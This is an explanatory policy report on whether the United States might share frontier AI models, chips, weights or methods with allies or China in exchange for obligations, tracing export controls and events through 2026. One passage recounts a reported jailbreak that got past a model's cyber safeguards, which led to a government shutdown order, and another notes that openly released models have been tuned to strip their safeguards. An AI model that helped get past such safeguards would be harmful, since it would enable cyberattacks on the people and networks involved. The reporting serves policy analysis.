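# Would the United States Agree to Share Frontier AI with Allies and Rivals under a Negotiated Deal?

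## What would it mean to share frontier AI, and with whom?

Frontier AI is the name for the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time. American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the strongest ones. Chinese companies come next, about seven months behind on the estimate that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adopts, and most other countries depend on what these two produce. The United States could therefore offer its technology abroad in return for something it wants, such as limits on a dangerous race to build ever stronger systems. A negotiated deal of this kind trades access to AI for obligations, which might be limits on development, inspections or political alignment. (The Trump administration's documents of late 2026 call all AI "Super Intelligence"; the ordinary term AI means the same thing.)

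Until 2026 American companies largely decided for themselves who could use their models. In June a government order took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide for 18 days, which prompted Rasser (2026) to argue for a middle course in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. By mid-July the administration was choosing which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The change also affected close allies. The administration had asked developers not to give new models before release to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. It dropped the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Straits Times article citing the Telegraph. The administration had not published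 its framework for such decisions by then, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed whether the framework forbids sharing models with foreign governments as one of the unknowns.

Proposals for a bargain appeared in the same months. The best known is Plan A, a verified US–China deal to slow AI and let other countries catch up. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this deal but does not predict it. Friedman replied in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a common danger does not settle disputes over relative power, and that Washington and Beijing would still have to fight over access to frontier research, among other things.

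### What there is to share

"Sharing AI" covers very different transfers. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) sorts them by stage of production into the resources that go into AI, access to the finished systems, and the money those systems earn. For a bargain between states, it is more useful to order them from what the giver can easily withdraw to what it can never get back.

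| What the recipient gets | What it can then do alone | Whether the giver can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Products and income of AI | Use the goods and spend the money; it learns nothing about building models | Future deliveries and payments, yes; past ones, no |
| Hosted access | Put the model's answers to use and build applications on them | Yes, at once; the answers already given remain |
| Rented compute | Train and run its own models while the contract lasts | Yes; models it has trained and copied out remain |
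| Chips | Train and run models out of the seller's sight | Hardly; the seller can refuse new chips and support |
| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model without its maker, given enough compute | No, once a copy is outside the giver's control |
| Algorithmic insights | Design and train new models, given compute and data | No |

Sharing income from AI is one of the safer forms of sharing. A government could tax AI profits and raise its foreign aid, or companies could bind themselves in advance to give away profits above a very high threshold, an idea called the Windfall Clause. But recipients have reason to doubt such promises. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023.

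With hosted access, the model stays on its owner's computers. As NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, describes it, users send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API, a channel by which one program calls another), but have no access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The owner can monitor, restrict or end their use, but cannot take back the outputs, and a recipient who collects enough of them can train another model to imitate the first, which is called distillation. Dennis and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer even this limited form of sharing in China in January 2025, well before the events of 2026.

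Compute means the chips and data centres on which AI runs. A cloud company that rents it out can adjust or cut the supply, and could classify its customers' workloads to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. A buyer who owns the chips escapes that supervision unless the chips have built-in controls, which Dennis and colleagues judge still need substantial research. An American-owned data centre on foreign soil falls between renting out compute and selling chips. In *The AI Export Dilemma* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024), Winter-Levy reports the worry that a host government with physical access could steal model weights or, if it believed a breakthrough was near, seize the building as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Nominally rented compute may therefore be hard to withdraw in a crisis.

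Weights are different because they are so easy to copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that nobody can recall them after release, and that anyone can then study, modify and pass them on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that people have already tuned thousands of openly released text models to switch off their safeguards. A government could still hand weights to one partner without publishing them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a model jointly owned by allies, which a licensed body in each participating state would hold and offer to users there through an API. The government sharing the weights would then depend on that body's good faith and its defences against theft.

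Algorithmic insights are knowledge of how to design and train models, including the code, the architecture and the procedures for refining a model after its main training. Dennis and colleagues stress that these insights do little for a country without chips, data and skilled staff. They also observe that the United States and China control far more compute than anyone else. Algorithmic insights, the item on the list that is hardest to take back once shared, are therefore worth little to most countries but a great deal to China.

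A government asked for a lasting promise, such as accepting inspectors or giving up building its own systems, will also place less value on anything Washington can withdraw at will. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient which plans around shared benefits and then loses them may end up more dependent than before, and foreign customers experienced some of this during the June interruption. A serious bargain would therefore tend towards the forms of sharing in the lower rows of the table, where the American risk is greatest.

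### Recipients and routes

The risk of sharing an item depends on who receives it. The closest allies are Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the partners of the United States in the Five Eyes intelligence arrangement. Winter-Levy adds treaty allies with key roles in producing AI, such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Japan and the Netherlands already give something in return by helping to enforce American restrictions on the chip trade.

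The United States and China also both court a group of countries that Winter-Levy calls swing states. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have capital and energy to offer, while India, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Türkiye have interests that only partly match American ones. If Washington refuses them, they can look elsewhere for at least some of what they want. Saudi Arabia, facing limits on its purchases of American chips, expanded its joint ventures with the Chinese companies Alibaba and SenseTime and put $400 million into the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Just Security compared the American and Chinese governments' AI plans and found that both now see a race for world market share and are trying to win it in much the same way, through open models and state-backed export promotion.

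China is the rival that matters most. Dennis and colleagues consider sharing with competitors in a scenario where the United States has become extremely dominant and wants to reassure them that their basic security and economic interests will survive. They expect any such programme to be harder politically and on security grounds. They also mention a small working precedent in which the United States gives China space surveillance data to prevent satellite collisions. The comparison is limited because a collision warning does not help China build better satellites, whereas weights or training methods would help it build better AI.

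Technology can reach any of these countries through ordinary sales, and most of it does. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) contrasts this passive spread through markets with deliberate efforts to distribute the gains. The American government sometimes supports these sales, though on a modest scale so far. Between January 2020 and September 2023, its export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million to finance foreign purchases of American AI.

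A second route is to give the technology away, either as aid or by publication. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that releasing a model's weights to everyone spreads the capacity to develop and govern AI beyond a few incumbents and lets poorer regions study and adapt the technology. By 2024, users in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. But publication gives Britain and China the same access, and the United States gets no commitment from either in return.

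In a negotiated exchange, the recipient takes on an obligation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of this idea. It suggests that access to frontier systems and their benefits might induce states to join a system of common rules, though it marks this as one of its more speculative suggestions. Only this kind of exchange would count as the deal in question. Sales and publication are still useful evidence because they show what Washington will tolerate when it gets only money, or nothing, in return.

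### How export controls work

The government can also attach conditions to a sale, mainly through export licences. Export controls prohibit sending American technology to certain countries or persons without government permission. For civilian goods with military uses, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies these controls, which are set out in the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the purpose. BIS can refuse the licence or attach terms to it.

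US export controls also apply inside the country. BIS's *Deemed exports* defines a deemed export as the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Nothing physical has to leave the country, as Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* tells its researchers. The law treats the release as an export to the person's home country, so an engineer who explains a controlled design to a Chinese colleague in California is considered to have exported it to China. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country, as International Trade Compliance Update explains. The rule exempts permanent residents and certain people protected under immigration law, according to the text reproduced in the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. For people with more than one nationality, the most recent one usually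 determines which country counts. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, if an Indian citizen becomes British, releases to that person then count as releases to the United Kingdom, even if they keep their Indian citizenship. A similar rule applies overseas, where a foreign firm that holds the technology may need permission before passing it to an employee from a third country.

The bureau, then called BXA, justified these controls by arguing that there is no more effective way to disclose design know-how than to work side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. It does not regulate hiring as such. According to BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, its policy is to approve an application if the rules would allow the technology to go to the person's home country, the risk of diversion is acceptable, and the applicant agrees to comply with its terms. American law thus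 already recognises that people carry technical knowledge with them, which is awkward for an industry that employs many foreigners. The June 2026 order applied this logic to the use of a finished model. It covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own staff, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) widened the controls on advanced chips and created a new one for the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose makers keep the weights to themselves. It cited the danger that AI would help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction and would support powerful cyberattacks. It also recognised large economic and social benefits where approved users worked under secure conditions, and made exceptions to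 let chips reach those users. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that the bureau soon announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

### Control, diffusion or leverage

A month before that rule appeared, Winter-Levy described the argument behind it. Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews with officials, companies and academics in the United States and abroad to distinguish three approaches to AI exports, but warned that the groupings were crude and that many people combined the approaches.

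Supporters of control wanted the most advanced chips, data centres and weights to stay within a small group of allies. Many were national security officials and analysts who expected AI to become far more powerful within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made the case in a widely read memo of June 2024, asking whether the infrastructure for the next Manhattan Project should be located in a Middle Eastern dictatorship. Supporters also argued that the race with China already tempted both sides to cut corners on safety, and that there would be even less room for careful testing if American exports brought a third or fourth country to the frontier.

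Diffusion was a strategy of spreading American AI abroad as fast as possible, though the word can also mean the spread of any technology between countries. Chipmakers, Meta and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen supported versions of the strategy. They argued that whoever enters a market first tends to keep it, and that export controls push customers to build their own technology or buy it elsewhere. American limits on satellite exports may have helped rival space industries grow in this way, and Britain's attempts to hoard textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly made British firms lose their foreign customers. Many supporters also expected AI to spread through economies over decades, as electricity did, so they thought a short head start would matter little.

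Much of this disagreement depends on timing. If AI becomes decisive within a few years, even briefly delaying a competitor may be worth the drawbacks. The satellite precedent applies only if another supplier exists, and in 2024 China could not make enough advanced chips for its own needs, let alone for export. Winter-Levy expected this shortage to end, and also predicted that a stark demonstration of a new capability would strengthen the case for control. The June 2026 order fits that prediction because, according to Anthropic, the government feared that users could bypass the safeguards on a model's cyber abilities.

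Leverage meant selling the technology in exchange for political concessions, negotiated country by country. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted concessions on AI itself: security against theft, reports of incidents, and checks on who rents large amounts of compute. Others would have asked for military bases, votes at the United Nations or distance from Huawei. The Biden administration was moving toward this approach, and its model was Microsoft's partnership with the Emirati company G42, which reportedly gave up its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. The slow bargaining dismayed Microsoft, and Emirati sources said that Beijing cited the delays as proof of American arrogance. Washington also needs to know what its technology is worth, because it could give away a strategic asset for minor concessions, or ask for so much that the customer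 may turn to China.

All of these approaches treat China as the competitor to outdo. Even under the leverage approach, the buyers are third countries, and one of their concessions is to distance themselves from Beijing. A deal with China would offer access in exchange for concessions to the country that the other deals were meant to isolate, and Washington would have to want Chinese restraint more than it wanted to keep its lead.

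## What does Washington already share with its allies, and on what terms?

People and companies in allied countries already use American frontier AI, mostly as ordinary paying customers. The US government has changed the terms of that access several times since January 2025. Twice in 2026 it interrupted its closest allies' access, and both times it relented within weeks. China could expect stricter terms than these allies got, unless it had much more to offer in return.

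### Country tiers and export promotion

In its January 2025 rule on AI diffusion, BIS tried to set terms for the whole world by dividing countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could import advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect a refusal. Most countries fell in between and faced national limits on the number of chips they could buy. Alliance membership did not guarantee the best terms. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle group.

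The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, with an exception for companies based in the favoured countries. A company from an allied country could therefore, in principle, have held the weights of a frontier model without a licence. Washington has not offered allies as much access in any later public document.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, so the exception never had any practical effect. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would burden companies with paperwork and damage relations with dozens of countries by ranking them as second-tier.

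The administration then turned to selling AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program. Under it, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps with financing and diplomacy. Explaining the program's aim at the Hudson Institute in January 2026, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, said the United States had to make American-led systems "the global default" to win the race for market share. On this view, Washington benefits just from having an ally run its economy on American AI, and the ally does not have to promise anything beyond payment.

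Washington asked for more from the Gulf states, which are partners but not treaty allies. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates, and to bring their security rules closer to American ones. That November the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. These are the clearest cases in the period of a foreign partner giving something other than money for American AI technology.

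### The June 2026 shutdown

Until 2026, American controls dealt mainly with chips and other hardware (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). Anthropic itself chose who could use Mythos, a model it announced in April 2026. Mythos is very good at finding flaws in computer code, which could help attackers as well as defenders. So instead of selling it openly, Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so that they could find flaws in their own systems before attackers did.

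Some of these organisations were foreign. Before the June order, Anthropic had given access to organisations in more than 15 countries, in health care, communications, power and water, according to a company statement cited in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The European Union was still asking for access so that it could study how the model might affect its security.

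On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* says the order called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see some frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The order also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a mandatory licensing system. A week later Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 for the general public, with safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5 for vetted organisations, with some of the safeguards on cyber abilities removed.

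In a letter on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. It made no exception for allies, so it covered British and Canadian users just as it would have covered a customer in China. The rule of January 2025 had treated British and Canadian companies as nearly equal to American ones.

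Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, including Americans. To comply any other way, it would have had to establish the citizenship of each user, and it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those affected included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, which had been using the latest version of Mythos.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, reconstructs the events from press reports. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a possible jailbreak (a way to get past a model's safeguards), and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. Officials then held a series of tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not persuade them. A senior White House official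 later described export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

Anthropic disputed the importance of the finding, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow, that less capable models could do much the same, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. They argued that Anthropic's models were good but not unique at finding flaws, and that Chinese models anyone can download were only months behind, so the order mostly took tools away from defenders. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, backed the administration but expected the matter to be easy to resolve.

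It seems unlikely that foreigners were the main concern, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The officials wanted Anthropic to fix a fault or hold back a product. The executive order they had just issued was voluntary, so they used a power that could compel the company.

The way the episode ended fits this reading. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for about 100 organisations but kept Fable 5 offline. It terminated the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported workaround more than 99% of the time. It was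 also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is.

These measures make the model harder to misuse, regardless of the user's nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the government's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Anthropic did not have to exclude foreigners, however. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reported the company's announcement that Fable 5 would be available globally again on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to a group of approved organisations, which Anthropic was still working with the government to widen, according to ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

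So Washington did trade access for obligations in June 2026, but with an American company. Allied governments lost access to the models and regained it without taking part in the deal. The quick reversal is some evidence that the administration was content for foreigners to use a frontier model once it considered the safeguards adequate. But when officials thought they faced an emergency, they treated Britain and China alike.

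### Allied reactions and the talks at Evian

European politicians concluded that they depended on a supplier that could cut them off at any moment. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and 2027 presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call and said that a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers were studying and British hospitals were piloting.

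Both men had political reasons to put it strongly, and the worry predated the order. Earlier in June the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. The week before the shutdown, Canada had published a national AI strategy that promised to build alliances to give Canadians a choice of AI tools. The order later gave supporters of these plans a very good example to cite.

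The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the shutdown. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries raised the idea of wider access with the Americans, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Three diplomatic sources told Reuters that the plan was to let selected "trusted partners" use advanced models from firms such as Anthropic. One of them said that a partner could be a country or a company. The distinction matters for a deal between states because a government can take on obligations for its whole territory, while a bank or a power company can promise only to use the model properly.

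The White House said publicly only that it had open communication with its allies and would address its security concerns with the model. The other G7 members were attracted by the prospect of stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. No public account of the dinner mentions conditions, such as common safety rules or limits on what the partners would build themselves.

Ten days later the State Department hosted a summit in Washington for Pax Silica, its programme for cooperating on AI supply chains. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), 35 countries signed a declaration on the opportunities of AI. The ban on foreign nationals was still in force when Helberg told them that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

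When asked about the contradiction, a State Department representative said that American dominance in technology was compatible with protecting critical technology. Helberg did not answer questions about Anthropic, but said that the government was releasing its most advanced models carefully so that friends and partners would not come under attack. This argument has some merit, because a model that can break into networks endangers allied networks too if criminals get past its safeguards. It is much weaker for the foreign hospitals and power companies that had been using Mythos to find their own weak points until the order cut them off too.

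The disagreement continued at NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, described allies as tired of waiting while Washington alternated between export controls and wider access through Glasswing. Their interest is understandable, since Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours in a government test, and American agencies were testing it for both cyber defence and digital espionage. Only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been able to evaluate it. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first.

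Stanciuc expected the subject to hardly come up in the official summit and to be argued over only in the corridors. If any group of states could claim a right to such a model, it would be NATO, whose members have promised to defend one another and prepare for attacks on computer networks. Yet in July its members were still asking for access one by one, while some were building their own defence AI.

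### Who approves early access

The government still had a say in model releases after the June order was withdrawn. On 26 June OpenAI introduced its GPT-5.6 models, which it had planned to open to everyone. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The group appears to have included only American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). OpenAI said it did not want such reviews to become permanent. The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

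By the middle of that month the White House also had to approve who took part in Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Constantin reported that the White House exercised this control through a programme called Gold Eagle and called participation voluntary, though people familiar with the matter disputed that. In the spring, a British power company that wanted Mythos had to convince only Anthropic. After July it also needed approval from the White House, which had not said how it would judge foreign applicants.

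In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework the executive order had called for, but declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. It adds that the government could secretly favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family had invested. In June the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had similarly described the executive order itself as an approval system that companies could not really refuse.

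Critics also doubted that anyone had worked out the standards. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, thought that officials had overreacted to predictable dangers for which they had hired no experts. PYMNTS quoted him calling the result an opaque, "almost vibes-based system". By September companies were eager to join what the administration now called its trusted partner programme, which gave members advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that the administration had not made clear to outsiders how the programme worked.

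Secrecy has a particular cost for allies. Besides the question of sharing with foreign governments, the unknowns that Conner listed in October included which models the framework covered and who was able to read it. A foreign government cannot meet conditions it has never seen, nor easily complain that Washington has broken them. The administration, for its part, keeps the freedom to decide each case as it likes. A treaty that exchanged access for limits on AI would take much of that freedom away. (Which parts of the American government would have to consent to such a treaty is a separate problem.)

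### The dispute over British testing

Britain had the most to lose from this arrangement because it had built an institution around early access to models. It set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the leading developers had since voluntarily let the institute test models before release, though no treaty obliged them or Washington to do so. Britain received early warning of dangerous capabilities, and the companies had their models examined by what Bloomberg calls the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. This is a modest form of sharing, because a tester learns what a model can do but not how to build one.

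On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until the American government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request the next day. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. The company said that only a set of American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the government to add domestic and international partners as fast as possible.

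A senior official gave two reasons: the government wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models, and it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with Britain's three years of testing models before their release. The request became public two days after President Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York.

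The first reason has some merit. A model that finds flaws quickly is most dangerous just after it appears, before anyone has fixed the flaws it can find, and each additional holder is another place it could leak from. These risks support giving American agencies a short head start, but they don't explain why a trusted tester like Britain should wait for the entire American review, since British tests might find a problem that the Americans had missed.

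The administration had reversed itself by 11 October. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, took the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude towards international safety work. Two days earlier, the president's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. There is no public sign that Britain made a concession to get its access back. It also gained no right to future models, because the companies were now allowed to share with the institute but not required to.

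### The San Francisco Declaration

In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI technology. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Financial Times report, counts nine signatories in total: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) also name Singapore, the tenth. The latter dates the signing to 15 November. Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to join the following week.

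The document belongs to Pax Silica, which began in December 2025 with a declaration by seven countries. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) presents the declaration as an agreement to build secure and innovative supply chains together. By the summer of 2026, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* considers the group promising but records complaints that it binds nobody, lacks focus, centres on the United States and leaves out Canada and Mexico. Canada's absence is strange for a group of trusted technology partners, since Canada is one of the Five Eyes.

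The San Francisco signatories agreed to better protect AI technologies that could give another state a military or intelligence advantage if it obtained them illegally. They will identify infrastructure that is vulnerable to interference and share information about which supplies come from too few places. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, the adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. The text does not name China, but its passages on economic coercion and unauthorised transfers almost certainly refer to it. The signing took place shortly before a meeting between President Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

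All this commits the partners to rather little. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The American contribution is also uncertain. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of it Congress had approved or the department had spent. Another project, worth up to $50 million, would speed verified cargo, including members' chips and machines, through customs, beginning in Panama. None of the published accounts mentions a promise of access to frontier models.

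Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the partners will treat protecting critical supply chains as a shared endeavour. Helberg explained that the United States needs this because the knowledge to design a chip, the machine that makes it and the port that ships it may all be in different countries. Several allies therefore control things that American companies need to build frontier AI. They could ask for secure access to the models in return, but there is no sign that they did so in San Francisco.

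### What allies received and what they gave

The arrangements of these two years can be set against the forms of sharing described earlier, from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| Form of sharing | Who received it | What they gave in return |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The public in most countries (Fable 5); vetted organisations in more than 15 countries (Mythos) | Payment from ordinary customers; a commitment to mainly defensive use from vetted organisations |
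| Testing before release | Britain's AI Security Institute, and a few other countries for Mythos | Expert testing |
| Chips | Allied buyers in general; G42 and Humain under special approvals | Payment; from the Emirates also investment and closer security rules |
| Weights of closed frontier models | No reported case | |
| Training methods | No reported case | |

For the strongest closed models, the public record shows only hosted access and testing. Intelligence agencies may share more among themselves, but such sharing would depend on decades of trust and would be a poor guide to what Washington might offer anyone else.

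The right-hand column is more relevant to a negotiated deal. In this period Washington asked its partners for money, investment, secure supply chains and protection against leaks to China. It is not known to have asked them to limit their own AI development or accept inspections in exchange for models. The allies had little reason to offer limits or inspections themselves, because most of them build no frontier models to limit, and until June 2026 they could buy what they wanted without promising anything.

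The record is therefore good evidence that the United States will let allies use its frontier AI, but weak evidence about whether it would trade that use for restraint. It also makes what Washington can offer less valuable. After June and September, an ally has to consider that a few officials may cut off its hosted access for some weeks, under rules it cannot read. Washington has so far given its allies neither a binding guarantee of access nor their own copies of the weights.

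## What has the United States been willing to sell to China or discuss with it?

China gets much less from the United States than the allies do. American AI companies officially bar Chinese users from their models, and there is no public record of Washington offering Beijing access to one. Chips are the exception, though since 2022 the US government has banned AI chip sales to China, allowed some, stopped them and allowed them again. It has also openly used chip sales in trade bargaining. Since May 2026 the two governments have also agreed to discuss the dangers of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads those discussions for the United States and also plays a large part in the trade negotiations.

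### Chip sales since October 2022

In October 2022 BIS cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and from much of the equipment needed to make them. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) describes the Biden administration's policy as an effort to delay Chinese frontier AI as far as it could. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, soon sold China versions with the same processing power but slower data exchange. BIS closed that gap a year later. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than its best chips but has fast memory, so it is poor for training large models but fairly good for running them.

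The Trump administration required a licence for H20 sales to China in April 2025, which stopped them, and reversed itself in July. Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers need and mostly buy from China. Bessent described the H20 controls as something the United States had used in the negotiations. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from sales of such chips to China. So Washington has already traded access to a controlled AI technology for magnets from China and a share of the chipmakers' revenue.

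China then bought very little. Its authorities questioned the security of the H20 and discouraged companies from ordering it. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. A government that wants its own chip industry may turn down American technology even when Washington is ready to sell.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, if the government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS set out the other terms in January 2026, and said it would review applications case by case instead of presuming a refusal. China could receive at most half as many chips of a given type as American customers had bought, and the exporter had to show that the sales would not cause a shortage for American buyers. A laboratory in the United States had to test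 the chips before shipment, and the buyer could not put them to military use. Nvidia still could not sell China its newest generation of chips, Blackwell. None of these terms required a Chinese developer to test its models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or slow its training.

The approvals were again slow to produce sales. Nvidia reported in February 2026 that it had not yet earned revenue from the H200 in China. In June the H200 was still a rare exemption from strict controls, according to 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026), a Chinese account of a speech by Bessent.

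The administration wants American AI to be the global default, and according to Werbach, it is content for even Chinese companies to depend on American chips and models. This helps to explain why it would sell to its main competitor. If that is right, the chips are a weaker bargaining tool than they seem, because Washington already expects to gain from selling them and Beijing has little reason to accept limits on its own AI in return.

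Many in Congress would rather sell China nothing. Fudan University noted in an analysis of the chip deals around the May summit that pressure in the United States for tighter controls had not eased and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill on the subject.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For a long time, a Chinese company that the controls barred from importing a chip could often rent the same chip in a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia, and train a model there over the internet. BIS moved against this on 15 November 2026, four days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

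The rule should keep companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo owns or controls them. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China. Sellers also need new licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. The rule is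 132 pages long, and the bureau issued it without the usual period for public comment.

Smuggling was a concern. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and that some of those chips may have reached China. But the rule goes beyond smuggling, and its stated aim is to prevent companies from countries of concern from training advanced models. It also affects friendly countries such as Singapore, which by one account signed the San Francisco Declaration on the same day but was still listed as a risky destination.

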